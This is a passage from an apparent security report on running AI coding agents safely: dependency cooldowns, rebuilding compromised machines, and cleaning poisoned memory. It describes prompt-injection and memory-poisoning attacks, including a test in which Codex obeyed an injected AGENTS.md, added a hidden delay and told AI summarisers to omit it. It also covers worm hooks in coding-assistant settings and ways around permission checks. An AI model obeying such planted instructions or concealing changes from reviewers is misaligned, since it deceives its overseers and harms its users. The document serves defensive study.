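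The rate of malicious releases also matters. If only one release in 100,000 were malicious, immediate installation would cause 1.0 capture in 100 years from malicious releases, compared with 1.6 captures under a seven-day wait. The calculation also treats all captures as equally harmful.

When the same wait applies to all updates, one day does better than seven in both columns. Most detection happens on the first day, while the risk from an unfixed flaw keeps growing. A longer wait is better only if the company can install security fixes separately.

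### Who finds malicious releases if everyone waits

One objection is that a cooldown works only because somebody else installs the release first. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* describes those people as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" whose compromise warns everyone else. If everyone waited seven days, there might be no victims to give that warning, and the malicious release would still be online on the eighth day. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), a short reply to Woodruff, also doubts that waiting is a real solution but accepts that it is easy.

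The usual reply is that security firms scan new releases as they appear, without waiting for a victim. Recent cases give this some support. Security firms caught the malicious agent-framework releases, and an outside researcher reported the malicious TanStack releases.

The evidence from Axios is mixed. StepSecurity, which sells security tools for software builds, reports that its scanner flagged the release. Its monitoring tool also recorded the malware contacting the attacker's server, but during a build of Backstage, a real project that had installed the release. The investigation of LiteLLM began only because the malware crashed a user's machine.

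Scanners can therefore find some malicious releases without a victim reporting them first, but a few cases can't show whether scanners find most of them this way. Researchers could record who first reported each malicious release and whether that person had been affected by it. They could also check whether detection slows as more projects adopt cooldowns. If it does, the detection shares in the calculation above will be too high.

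Registries could make detection less dependent on victims by giving scanners new releases before ordinary users. The Ruby package server gem.coop already offers an optional version of its index that holds releases back for 48 hours. A delay at the registry would also remove the need, criticized in the free-rider article, for every package manager and project to set up its own cooldown.

### A fast route for security fixes

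Operators can reduce both risks by installing verified security fixes quickly and delaying all other updates. Dependabot already works roughly this way, proposing security updates immediately and ordinary updates after three days. However, GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* cautions that Dependabot proposes security fixes immediately only if the project has enabled security updates, which also require the dependency graph and alerts.

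A cooldown can block an urgent fix if there is no way to bypass it. *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* (Shigeoka, 2025) describes a project that had to add an exception because its 24-hour wait blocked such a fix. If a cooldown prevents npm's automatic repair command from installing a fix, npm keeps the vulnerable version, displays a warning and returns an error. An unattended agent might ignore both the warning and the error. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, instead lifts the wait automatically when the installed version has a security advisory.

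The fast route gives an attacker a reason to make a malicious release look like a security fix. If the company relied on release notes, the attacker could write "urgent security fix" in them. The attacker could also file a bug report that instructs the coding agent to install a particular update before investigating. The agent should therefore not decide which updates take the fast route, and that decision should depend on an advisory from outside the project. Even an advisory isn't conclusive, because an attacker who controls a project could disclose a real flaw and publish malware as its fix.

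An attacker could also wait for a genuine fix and publish a newer, malicious release soon after. An update tool that takes the newest version would skip the fix and install the malware. The company should therefore install only the exact version the advisory lists, after recording its hash.

Exempting a whole package from a security check can also let in a malicious release. pnpm has a setting, separate from its cooldown, that refuses releases with weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones. It blocked Axios 0.30.3, a genuine release, so a user might have exempted the whole package. That exemption would also have admitted version 0.30.4, which the attacker published. Santos-Grueiro found 290 repositories that exempt whole packages from this check. An exception to a cooldown should likewise cover only one version of a package.

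For security updates, Dependabot sets the waiting period in pnpm and Yarn to zero so that their cooldowns don't block the fix. This could presumably also let in newly published indirect dependencies. An npm exception applies only to the named package, so that package's dependencies still have to wait.

Strict verification can delay genuine fixes. In 2023, a maintainer of semver, a widely used JavaScript package, published a security fix for an older version by hand, without a provenance attestation. Santos-Grueiro tested pnpm's evidence check on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and found that it stopped 16 from installing, 14 of them because of this fix. The company should therefore have a person review a fix that lacks provenance instead of rejecting it automatically.

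For the archive library, the company could use this procedure:

1. A service outside the agent's machine checks advisories for the installed version and alerts a reviewer.
2. The reviewer confirms that the flaw affects the agent and that the advisory lists the new version as its fix.
3. The service checks the release's provenance, scans it and runs the agent's tests in a sandbox with no credentials.
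4. The company approves that version and its hash, while any other new dependency remains subject to the cooldown.

If the reviewer isn't satisfied, the company can stop the agent from opening attachments until the release has been out for a few days. The agent can do less during that time, but the company doesn't have to choose between keeping a known flaw and installing an unverified fix.

### Rebuilds that fetch the latest versions

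Frequent rebuilds can increase the risk from malicious releases if each rebuild downloads the latest packages. If a malicious release is online for the median of 3.1 hours, an agent rebuilt weekly at a random time has about a 2% chance of installing it, and an agent rebuilt daily has a 13% chance. An agent rebuilt every two hours is certain to install it. An agent that gets a new machine for each bug report would therefore be particularly exposed.

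The next rebuild would come too late to prevent theft, so the company should separate rebuilding from updating. Each rebuild should install only packages whose versions and hashes match an approved lock file, and only the fast and slow update routes should be able to change that file.

The lock file must include the dependencies of skills. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm SafeDep in which a skill's script requested a package without specifying a version. An attacker could publish a malicious version after a reviewer had approved the skill, and the script would download it on its next run. Pinning the package to a specific version would prevent this.

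A seven-day cooldown is less reliable without a lock file, because the cutoff date moves forward each day and two rebuilds a day apart can produce machines with different package versions. Some package managers accept a fixed cutoff date instead, which makes the choice of versions repeatable but also holds back every later fix until somebody changes the date.

Lock files and cooldowns can also conflict. If the company has explicitly set a cooldown, recent versions of pnpm check the age of locked releases during installation and stop if one is too new. A security fix approved in the morning could block every rebuild for the rest of the day, unless the company lists that exact version as an exception.

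The coding agent shouldn't be able to change these settings, since an injected instruction could make it reduce the wait to zero. The company can enforce the cooldown in its internal copy of the packages and block direct access to public registries. It should also check the lock file against new advisories before each rebuild, because rebuilds will keep installing the locked version even after researchers find that it is malicious or vulnerable.

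## Whether a rebuild removes the attacker

Deleting the coding agent's virtual machine removes everything that exists only on that machine. But an attacker with a few days of access can leave footholds in places that the new machine will read, trust or connect to. The table lists these places and how to remove a foothold from each.

| Where the foothold is | Example | Does a new machine remove it? | What removes it |
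|---|---|---|---|
| Running processes and disk | A startup script or an added login key | Yes, if the old disk goes too | Deleting the machine and its disk, then starting from a clean image |
| Memory and saved instructions | A line telling the agent to paste settings into replies | Only if the operator doesn't restore the files | Restoring a version from before the compromise and reviewing anything newer |
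| Restored backups | A saved folder with the planted line or a stolen token in it | No | Using a backup that predates the compromise and contains no credentials |
| Outside services | A scheduled cloud job, or a consent that lets the attacker's application use an account | No | Finding and deleting it in each service |
| Copied credentials | The repository token on the attacker's computer | No | Revoking the token at the service that issued it |
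| Code repositories | A settings file that runs a program when a coding assistant opens the project | No | Deleting the file from every branch |
| Image or dependency | A malicious package on the approved list | No, each rebuild installs it again | Removing the package and making a new image |
| The system that performs the rebuild | An altered script in the scheduler | No | Rebuilding that system first, from a separate machine and account |

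Restarting a machine removes much less than rebuilding it. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that QClaw, a variant of OpenClaw, doesn't protect the integrity of its startup process. An attacker with enough privileges could edit a startup script, schedule a job or add a login key, and regain control after every reboot even if the operator had closed the original way in. Deleting the disk removes these changes, but they would survive a rebuild if the operator had made the "clean" image by copying a machine already in use.

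Footholds in outside services are easy to miss because replacing the agent's token doesn't affect them. An application given consent to use an account holds a separate token, and an access key that the attacker created with the agent's token keeps working after that token expires. Microsoft therefore includes a review of consents in its response plan for compromised agents, and advises investigators to look for sudden changes in an application's permissions. The company with the coding agent should list every key, consent, scheduled job and user account created since the compromise. That list will be short if the agent worked through a credential broker, but it could cover the whole cloud account if the agent held an administrator's key.

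An attacker who controls the rebuild system can reinstall malware during every rebuild while the logs record a success. The coding agent's account has no access to the scheduler or the image store, so the attacker would need another flaw or another stolen credential to reach either one. If investigators find signs that an attacker controlled the rebuild system, the company can't trust any machine that system has built.

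### A dependency that rewrites the agent's instructions

Many coding agents read a project file named AGENTS.md, where developers describe their conventions, and treat its contents as trusted. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (April 2026) shows how a malicious dependency can exploit this trust.

NVIDIA's testers wrote a small program that printed a greeting and used a malicious library they had also written. A developer asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change the greeting. Codex started the task in a new isolated environment, with the agent's internet access turned off. When the build step ran the library, the library detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file instructing the agent to ignore the developer's request, add a five-minute delay to the program and not mention the delay in its description of the change.

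Codex followed the file. It also inserted a comment asking AI summarisers to leave out the delay, and the resulting summary did so.

Deleting the environment and AGENTS.md doesn't remove the attacker while the project's dependency list still includes the malicious library. The next task installs the library again, the build runs it, and the library writes the false instructions to AGENTS.md again. A company that starts a new machine for each bug report would run the library with every report. Protecting AGENTS.md from changes would block the false instructions, but the library could still run its own code.

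NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack does not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since a malicious dependency can already run code.

OpenAI is right about how the attacker gets in, but the attack makes recovery harder. Malicious code confined to a disposable environment is removed when that environment is deleted, whereas the agent's proposed change stays in the repository and may reach customers after a merge. Turning off internet access didn't prevent this because the harmful change was part of the agent's normal output. A reviewer would have seen the delay by reading the changed lines, but not by relying on the summary.

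### Worms in coding assistants' settings

Mini Shai-Hulud, the worm that spread through TanStack's packages in May 2026, used project settings as a foothold. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes two changes the worm makes. In Claude Code's settings, it adds a hook that runs a program at the start of every session, before the user types anything. In the settings of the code editor VS Code, it adds a task that runs when somebody opens the project's folder. Both restart the credential stealer and search the computer for more projects to infect.

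The worm spreads these files beyond the infected computer by committing them to every branch of a repository that it can reach, according to the software company WorkOS. Downloading an infected repository does nothing by itself, but opening the copy in VS Code or Claude Code runs the malware. According to Backslash Security, the VS Code task runs a script in Claude Code's folder, while the Claude Code hook runs one in VS Code's folder. Deleting only one of the two settings files therefore still lets the other one run the malware.

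A rebuilt coding agent could be infected within its first minute, even without installing a malicious package. It would download the company's code, start a session and run a malicious hook stored in that code. This happens only if the agent's harness runs hooks stored in a project, so the company should configure the harness to load hook settings only from the machine image.

Another wave of attacks, Miasma, followed on 3 June. Hive Security (2026) counts 57 npm packages and more than 286 malicious versions, and warns that removing the package is not enough once the hooks are in place. It recommends checking editor and coding assistant settings and automated build files before opening an unfamiliar project.

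The company can also monitor these two settings files for unauthorised changes, and *Mini Shai-Hulud Claude Code or VS Code Persistence Hook Injection Analytic* (Beardslee, 2026) provides a trial detection rule for this. A rule tied to particular files will miss a worm that targets a different assistant. The company can cover more cases by requiring a second person to approve any change to a file that can start a program.

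Several security firms describe the same files and the same way of starting the malware, so the mechanism is well established. The company therefore has to clean its repositories, including old branches that nobody has used for months, before it lets a rebuilt agent open them.

### How long planted memories last

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) reports that OpenClaw loads all its persistent files into the model's context at the start of each session, and that the agent can edit those files itself. A sentence planted in one of these files can therefore affect every later session, even if there is no malicious program on the machine.

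*ZoneClaw* (2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles restoring a workspace after a rebuild. An agent first performs a task that may plant text in its instruction, memory or tool-notes files. The experimenters archive those files and load them into a fresh container with a new OpenClaw process and no conversation history, where the agent performs a second task. If the agent misbehaves in the second task, the cause must be in the restored files.

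Other experiments in 2026 measured how often planted memories survive and take effect. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. In each case, the agent encountered malicious content during an ordinary task and later received a normal request that might make it recall that content. In one example, OpenClaw saved a "Rule 6" in its memory file, which told it to share a home's lock and camera details with an after-sales group. It followed the rule when the homeowner later asked for a maintenance summary.

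In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations to simulated office assistants. The assistants used five memory designs and four models, and each had already processed a simulated week of work.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who controls only a document that the assistant reads. The document contains a reusable block of text designed to make the assistant save a false memory about its user. The memory stays dormant until a later conversation brings it up.

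*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) added malicious text to one tool result, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks with no further action by the attacker. The results below are for tasks in a single field, such as banking, and use malicious text that an AI model had optimised against each memory system.

| Experiment | Malicious memory stored | Harmful effect later |
|---|---|---|
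| Chen and colleagues | 84.2% of cases | 50.3% of all cases |
| Torres and colleagues | About 98% | About 60% on average |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, memories meant to change an agent's actions | 6.5% to 97%, where the model controls its own memory | 3% to 66% of related tasks, where a separate program manages memory |
| Yang and colleagues | 77% to 100% of runs | At least one later task in 30% to 71% of runs |

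The rates aren't directly comparable because each experiment counts success differently. They also measure what happens after malicious content reaches the agent, not how often it gets there. Still, they show that a new session offers little protection if the agent keeps its old memory. The results also vary widely by model. In the third row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5% of the malicious memories and GPT-5.4 stored 97%.

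Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack on live web assistants. It planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on both ChatGPT and Claude, but they chose examples that had already worked, so these success rates aren't typical.

A rebuilt agent can pass a harmless test while a planted memory is still in place. In the agent tasks that Pulipaka and colleagues designed, the memory manager retrieved the malicious memory for 94% to 98% of related requests but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. In a banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the memory system had stored the malicious text word for word but left it out of its search results. The company therefore has to inspect what the agent has stored as well as how it behaves.

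Planted memories can also multiply. When an agent acts on one, the record of that session may become a new malicious memory. Yang and colleagues found that in 37% to 63% of later sessions in which the agent retrieved malicious content, depending on the memory system, at least some of it came from an entry created or altered after the original attack. An operator who deletes only the first malicious entry would leave these later ones behind.

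Filling the memory with harmless material can weaken the attack, but not reliably. Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into each memory system before a mixed series of tasks. There were no later harmful actions in runs with Letta, but 45% of runs with Memora still included at least one.

### What clearing and filtering achieve

Erasing the whole memory removes every planted entry in it, along with everything useful. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that stored the wrong label for a button on a web page, then derived two more memories from the mistake. After a full reset, the agent gave a different wrong answer because it had also lost useful context. Another repair method deleted all three bad memories, but the agent produced the original wrong label again. The method that worked traced which memories depended on the mistake, deleted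 them and read the page again. The method's developers chose this single example, so it doesn't show how often tracing works.

Agents are unreliable at cleaning their own memory. When Chen and colleagues gave poisoned agents a clean-up task, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but kept all the required good memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. For OpenClaw with its file-based memory, the rate of doing both ranged from 46% to 88%, depending on the model. Each case ran only once per configuration, so small differences between models may be chance. Even a high average success rate wouldn't justify letting a compromised agent decide which of its notes to keep.

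A record of where each memory came from is more useful. *memorywire* (2026) tested seven ways of cleaning a memory store that contained 30 malicious entries. Its score combines the removal of malicious entries, the retention of good ones and resistance to the problem returning:

score = harmonic mean of removal and retention × resistance

Deleting all entries from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best result. A set of tools that inspects content for signs of attack scored 0.036, because the planted entries looked like plausible facts. When an entry from a trusted source was true except for an embedded malicious instruction, no automatic method could remove the instruction without also losing the true part.

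Memorywire and the benchmark have the same developer. The benchmark is designed to give a full wipe a score of zero because a wipe retains nothing, so a company can't use it to decide whether its agent's memory is worth keeping. The coding agent also learns much of what it knows while working on strangers' bug reports, so deleting every note from an untrusted source could remove most of its memory.

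After someone notices harmful behaviour, *MemAudit* (2026) estimates how much each memory contributed to it, looks for memories with unusual links to the rest, and ranks the most suspicious for removal. This substantially reduced attack success in two test settings, but the method can't help while a planted memory is dormant.

Filters can instead check entries before the agent saves them. One version of the filter that Torres and colleagues propose has a language model score each candidate memory from 0 to 1, then calculates:

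vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

An entry's vulnerability is its type score multiplied by one minus its origin score. The type score is higher for entries that tell the agent what to do, and the origin score is higher for trusted sources. The filter rejects an entry if its vulnerability is 0.6 or more, or if the model doesn't consider it useful enough. An instruction (1.0) from an untrusted email (0.2) scores 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the filter rejects it. A workflow (0.7) from the same email scores 0.56, so it passes if the model considers it useful. A false contact address (0.1) from that email scores only 0.08.

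The strictest version of the filter also rejects entries that the model flags as potentially changing the agent's behaviour. Torres and colleagues report that their defences, which include a second check when the agent retrieves a memory, made attacks succeed far less often, with little loss of usefulness.

An attacker who knows about a defence can often adapt to it. Pulipaka and colleagues used an optimised warning in the system prompt to reduce the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 stored false memories about behaviour to 6.2%. The rate rose to 64.6% when they adapted the attack to the warning. The defence held completely for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack that still works when a defence filters out unusual wording or paraphrases the text. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing prompt-injection defences only partly cover memory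 attacks.

Filtering can reduce the number of entries a person has to review, but the evidence doesn't support using it alone to approve a memory file after a known compromise.

### Choosing a backup

Restoring either of Microsoft's two kinds of OpenClaw backup can bring back an attacker's instructions, because both contain the agent's saved instructions, where an attacker would plant new ones. The full copy, unlike the workspace copy, can also bring stolen tokens back into use. If the operator restores neither, the agent loses its working state.

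A backup is safe only if it predates the compromise or somebody has checked what changed afterwards. Going by Mandiant's median dwell times for 2025, a backup made a week before discovery would have postdated the compromise in at least half of all cases, and one made three months before discovery would have done so in at least half of the espionage cases. A backup made during an intrusion may be clean, but the operator can't assume that it is.

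The choice is easier for the coding agent because its rebuild restores only the memory file from a backup. If the company dates each saved version of that file, a reviewer can see which lines predate the compromise.

### Saving evidence before wiping the machine

One objection to rapid rebuilds is that they destroy evidence investigators need. Deleting the machine removes the attacker's programs, temporary files and anything that existed only in working memory. Without this evidence, the company may not discover how the attacker got in or which other systems to check, and it may rebuild the agent with the same weakness.

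The usual advice is to capture the evidence before rebuilding. A virtual machine makes this fairly easy, because its host can pause it and copy its disk and working memory. Investigators can study the copy while the company rebuilds the agent. The copy may contain live credentials and private code, so it needs restricted storage. Investigators should examine it without connecting it to the company's network.

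Pausing the machine before revoking its credentials can also prevent further damage. Borecraft reports that Mini Shai-Hulud installs a background program that monitors the stolen GitHub token and deletes the user's home directory if GitHub rejects it. A company that revoked the token first could therefore destroy its own evidence. The program can't run while the machine is paused, so the company can revoke the token immediately while it copies the disk. It should also check any other machine for the program before revoking that machine's token.

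This reply doesn't fully answer the objection for routine rebuilds. If nobody suspects a compromise, the company has no particular reason to save the disk, and starting a new machine for every bug report could erase the traces of an attack within the hour. Saving every disk would solve this but use a lot of storage. The company could use less by saving only the files that differ from the image, the versions of the memory file, and the logs from the broker and egress proxy. It should keep them for several months, because espionage can go unnoticed for that long.

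### Recovering the coding agent

Suppose the agent opens a malicious archive on 3 March. On 20 March the egress proxy blocks an attempt to upload private code to an unfamiliar account. The company doesn't yet know when or how the compromise began.

1. **Stop the agent.** The scheduler stops sending it work, and the host pauses the virtual machine and cuts its network connection. The agent doesn't get the half hour to finish that it would have before a routine rebuild.
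2. **Preserve the evidence.** The company copies the disk and working memory, and protects the outside logs from deletion. It also saves the bug report and its attachment.
3. **Revoke access.** The company cancels the repository token, the cloud key and the agent's credential for the broker. It then removes any keys, consents and scheduled jobs that the attacker could have created. If copying the disk takes more than a few minutes, revocation should not wait for it.
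4. **Choose a state older than the compromise.** The investigators trace the attacker's first process to the archive, so they select the memory file that a reviewer approved on 2 March. They also examine every change the agent has proposed since 3 March, including those already merged.
5. **Rebuild.** The company makes a new image from its list of approved components and includes all current fixes. The image from 2 March would be free of this attacker's files, but it would contain the flaw in the archive library. The company deletes the old machine once investigators have confirmed that their copies are readable.
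6. **Issue new credentials.** After checking that the old credentials no longer work, the company gives new ones only to the new machine.
7. **Review the newer memory.** A reviewer goes through the lines added between 3 and 20 March and restores only those that someone can confirm from another source. The agent can work with the older file in the meantime.

Investigators may find an earlier sign of the attacker after the agent has returned to work, such as a strange request to the broker on 24 February. The company would then have to repeat steps 4 to 7 with an older state. If investigators can't date the compromise, starting with an empty memory file is safer than guessing, provided the agent can relearn the project in a reasonable time.

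The company also has to clean its repositories between steps 4 and 5. Otherwise, a settings file committed on 10 March could start the malware again when the new agent opens its first project.

### When an unfixed flaw lets the attacker back in

A rebuild gives little protection while the attacker's original way in is still open. Until the archive library is fixed, the rebuilt agent could open the same attachment and be compromised again that day, without the attacker doing anything further.

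Planted memories can return in the same way. Yang and colleagues inserted their malicious text only once, but a bug report stays available until somebody removes it. If the company cleans the memory file but leaves the bug report in place, the agent may read the report again and save the same instruction.

The company should therefore close the route the attacker used before the agent returns to full service. If the route was the archive library, the company should replace the library, refuse attachments, or unpack them in an isolated sandbox until a fix exists. If it was a malicious package, the company has to remove the package from the lock file. If it was an instruction injected through a bug report, the company should hide the report from the agent and keep a copy for the investigators.

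If nobody can work out how the attacker got in, the company should assume the route is still open. It could restart the agent with read access to one repository and no ability to publish comments or install packages, then restore its other permissions as the investigation rules out possible routes. The saved archive may help shorten this period, because the library's maintainer can use it to find and fix the flaw.

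## What the controls cost, and when not to deploy an agent

Even a well-isolated coding agent can leak one repository or get a flaw past a reviewer, and the controls that limit the damage take money and staff time. An operator can avoid much of the risk and the cost by keeping the agent away from anything sensitive, or by not deploying it.

### Advice against sensitive access

On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They say that until security practices and standards mature, organisations should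 prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk. They advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to let the system's designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, but they set no threshold for "low-risk".

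Taken literally, the low-risk rule is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. The agencies acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work, and they recommend safeguards for high-stakes actions, even though an organisation that followed the rule would never let an agent take such actions. They also describe a phased deployment in which access and autonomy grow as the operator gains experience. The rule therefore seems to be a starting point for today's agents, with no fixed date for relaxing it.

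Microsoft's researchers write of OpenClaw that "for most environments, the appropriate decision may be not to deploy it". They reason that the software has few built-in security controls, and that running it exposes a machine, accounts and data to whatever the agent reads.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is less discouraging about the same software. Its *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) advises organisations to keep the open-source version out of mission-critical systems, including those that handle sensitive data, and advises individuals not to use it for financial transactions. IMDA cites a count of more than 400 disclosed flaws by late April, over 10 of them critical, although the maintainers have fixed many. It still presents its aim as using agents within clear limits rather than avoiding them. Microsoft contributed to the IMDA case study, so IMDA's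 advice isn't fully independent of Microsoft's.

### The case for giving agents access

An agent with no private data, no accounts and no power to act has little for an attacker to steal, but it can't do much work either. IMDA likewise says that personal assistants need autonomy and broad access to be helpful. It asks users to accept that risk deliberately, not just by leaving the default settings in place.

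Refusing to deploy an agent can also make a company less secure. People still have to reproduce the bugs, and they can make mistakes or fall for phishing emails. A known flaw also stays unpatched longer if the developers have less help.

A ban may not stop staff from using agents. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards "less governed alternatives". A developer whose company refuses to provide an agent can run one on a laptop with a personal account, and the company then has no broker, no log and no way to shut it down. OpenAI sells agents and gives no data to support its warning, but the risk it describes is plausible.

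Usage records show that people remove controls they find tiresome. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have either bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

These are records of behaviour, so they don't depend on how a survey worded its questions. But they cover one product, and Anthropic published them to promote a replacement for permission prompts. They don't show how many users moved to unapproved tools, or how many organisations isolate their agents, use credential brokers or rebuild on a schedule.

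*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined, and in 80 of them the actions had gone through without anyone looking at them. Some users turned off the review prompts because a session could produce hundreds.

Supporters of wider access can also point to higher output. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode, in which a model reviews most actions instead of the user, submit about 25% more code changes. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and proposed three code changes. Neither is a controlled comparison, and the most productive developers may have been the first to adopt the feature. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends that productivity studies also count the effort of supervising agents, which a tally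 of code changes leaves out.

This argument is strongest against controls that interrupt people. A developer may not notice a broker or an egress proxy until it blocks something. OpenAI recommends explaining which control blocked the task and what evidence would justify an exception, so the developer has an alternative to working around the control.

### What a fresh machine costs

Hosted platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore and E2B run each agent in its own small virtual machine, according to *Tide* (2026), so many operators already pay for a separate machine. The extra cost of a rebuild policy depends on how often those machines start and stop.

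In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded agents doing coding and command-line tasks, then calculated the cost at Amazon's prices for small virtual machines. The processors were idle more than 80% of the time, so shutting the machine down after every tool call cut the running cost by 65%. But saving and restoring its state each time raised the total to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on.

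A machine that lasts for a whole task avoids most of that expense. If leaving the machine on costs 1, the reduced running cost is 0.35, so saving and restoring account for the other 4.55. A task with 50 calls would need one save-and-restore cycle instead of 50, which would add 4.55/50, or about 9%, to the machine's bill, assuming every cycle costs the same. A clean rebuild should cost less because it doesn't have to save the old machine's state.

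Park and colleagues calculated prices but didn't measure how long a new machine takes to start. Cloudflare's Moltworker needs one to two minutes, which would matter little for a bug fix that takes an hour but a lot for a script that runs in seconds. *Readie* (2026) describes a way to shorten the wait by copying each sandbox from a snapshot that already contains most of the packages a script needs. In tests on 15,000 scripts, this reduced both the start-up time and the total time. Like any machine image, the snapshot should contain only approved components.

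The 4.9 figure also excludes any work lost when a rebuild clears the agent's memory, because the machines in that calculation kept their state. In another experiment, which hints at the effect of such a loss, Park and colleagues varied how much text an agent could keep in view during a task. Avoiding overflows raised the success rate from 55% to as much as 95%, which OpenClaw reached on long research tasks. Agents did best on coding and command-line tasks with small or medium amounts of text in view.

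Interrupting a research agent halfway through a task may therefore be more disruptive than interrupting a coding agent. The experiment didn't test notes carried over from earlier tasks, like those in the coding agent's memory file. The company could measure that file's value by giving the agent 20 old bug reports with the file and the same 20 without it, then comparing the time, model charges and number of correct fixes.

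### What approval costs

Answering an approval request takes only a few seconds. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. They were already watching the screen, so the figure excludes the time a real agent spends waiting for somebody to respond.

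Those eight seconds provided limited protection. The participants allowed about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task and refused about 6% of the actions the task required.

Asking less often didn't help in this study. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participant. Participants in this group spent 120 seconds and allowed 46% of the excessive actions. A third group set rules in advance, but chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. Yan added participants to the third group after the random assignment, and nobody had real money or data at stake. The session was also too short to show much about fatigue.

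Anthropic tested a longer series of requests by paying 1,053 testers to complete coding work and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic reports that its automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic was also comparing them with its own feature.

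Reviewers of real code seem to lose attention too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes proposed by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%, while reviews took 3.5 times as long to arrive. Their approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so they hadn't become more lenient overall. Some of the shift may be justified trust, but a company that relies on human review to catch subtle flaws should expect that review to weaken over time.

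Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a command, or because plans more often need changes that have nothing to do with safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadline pressure, so a tool shouldn't treat it as permission for similar future actions.

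Replacing people with an automatic reviewer saves time, but the reviewer misses some actions it should block. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The automatic reviewer is a reasonable choice for routine commands on a disposable machine, where a missed action does limited harm.

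The same article calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours this takes. A company can measure it by recording the time its staff spend changing the egress list, broker operations and approved components.

### How much risk an agent is worth

Suppose an agent produces work worth *b* a year, its controls and supervision cost *c*, and one capture would cost *H*. The company breaks even when the expected number of captures per year is:

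*r* = (*b* − *c*) / *H*

As an illustration, suppose the coding agent is worth $100,000 a year after its costs. If a capture would expose all the company's code and cloud accounts and cost $5 million, *r* is 0.02, so the company would need to expect less than one capture in 50 years to justify deploying the agent. If a capture could expose only one repository and cost $500,000, *r* is 0.2, and the company would need to expect less than one in five years.

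Since the real capture rate is unknown, a company can't be confident of staying below one capture in 50 years. It has much more control over *H*, because it decides what the agent can reach. Even a company that expects few attacks therefore has good reason to follow the Five Eyes agencies and start with low-risk tasks.

The formula is a poor guide if one loss could bankrupt the company or seriously harm other people. In that case, the company should withhold the access that makes such a loss possible, even if the average cost is low.

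### Three deployments compared

The table applies this reasoning to three agents, assuming that each has the controls described below it.

| Agent | What an attacker could still do | When to rebuild | What rules out deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent using public data | Plant false claims in a report, run up charges or attack other sites | After each report, and at least weekly during long projects | The research question is secret, or another system acts on reports nobody has checked |
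| Coding agent | Copy the code it can read or hide a flaw in a proposed fix | After each bug report | The company can't limit its token to one repository, or can't prevent it from merging its own changes |
| Invoice agent that can pay | Send money that the company may not get back | After each batch of invoices, and at least daily | The payment system can't enforce limits, or the agent can add or change payees |

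The research agent reads whatever strangers publish, so it will probably encounter an injected instruction. But it holds no private data or company accounts, so it fits the Five Eyes agencies' low-risk category well. It needs its own machine outside the company network, a spending limit on its model account and a block on connections to internal addresses. It doesn't need a strict list of approved sites or approval for each page, which would slow its work without protecting anything valuable.

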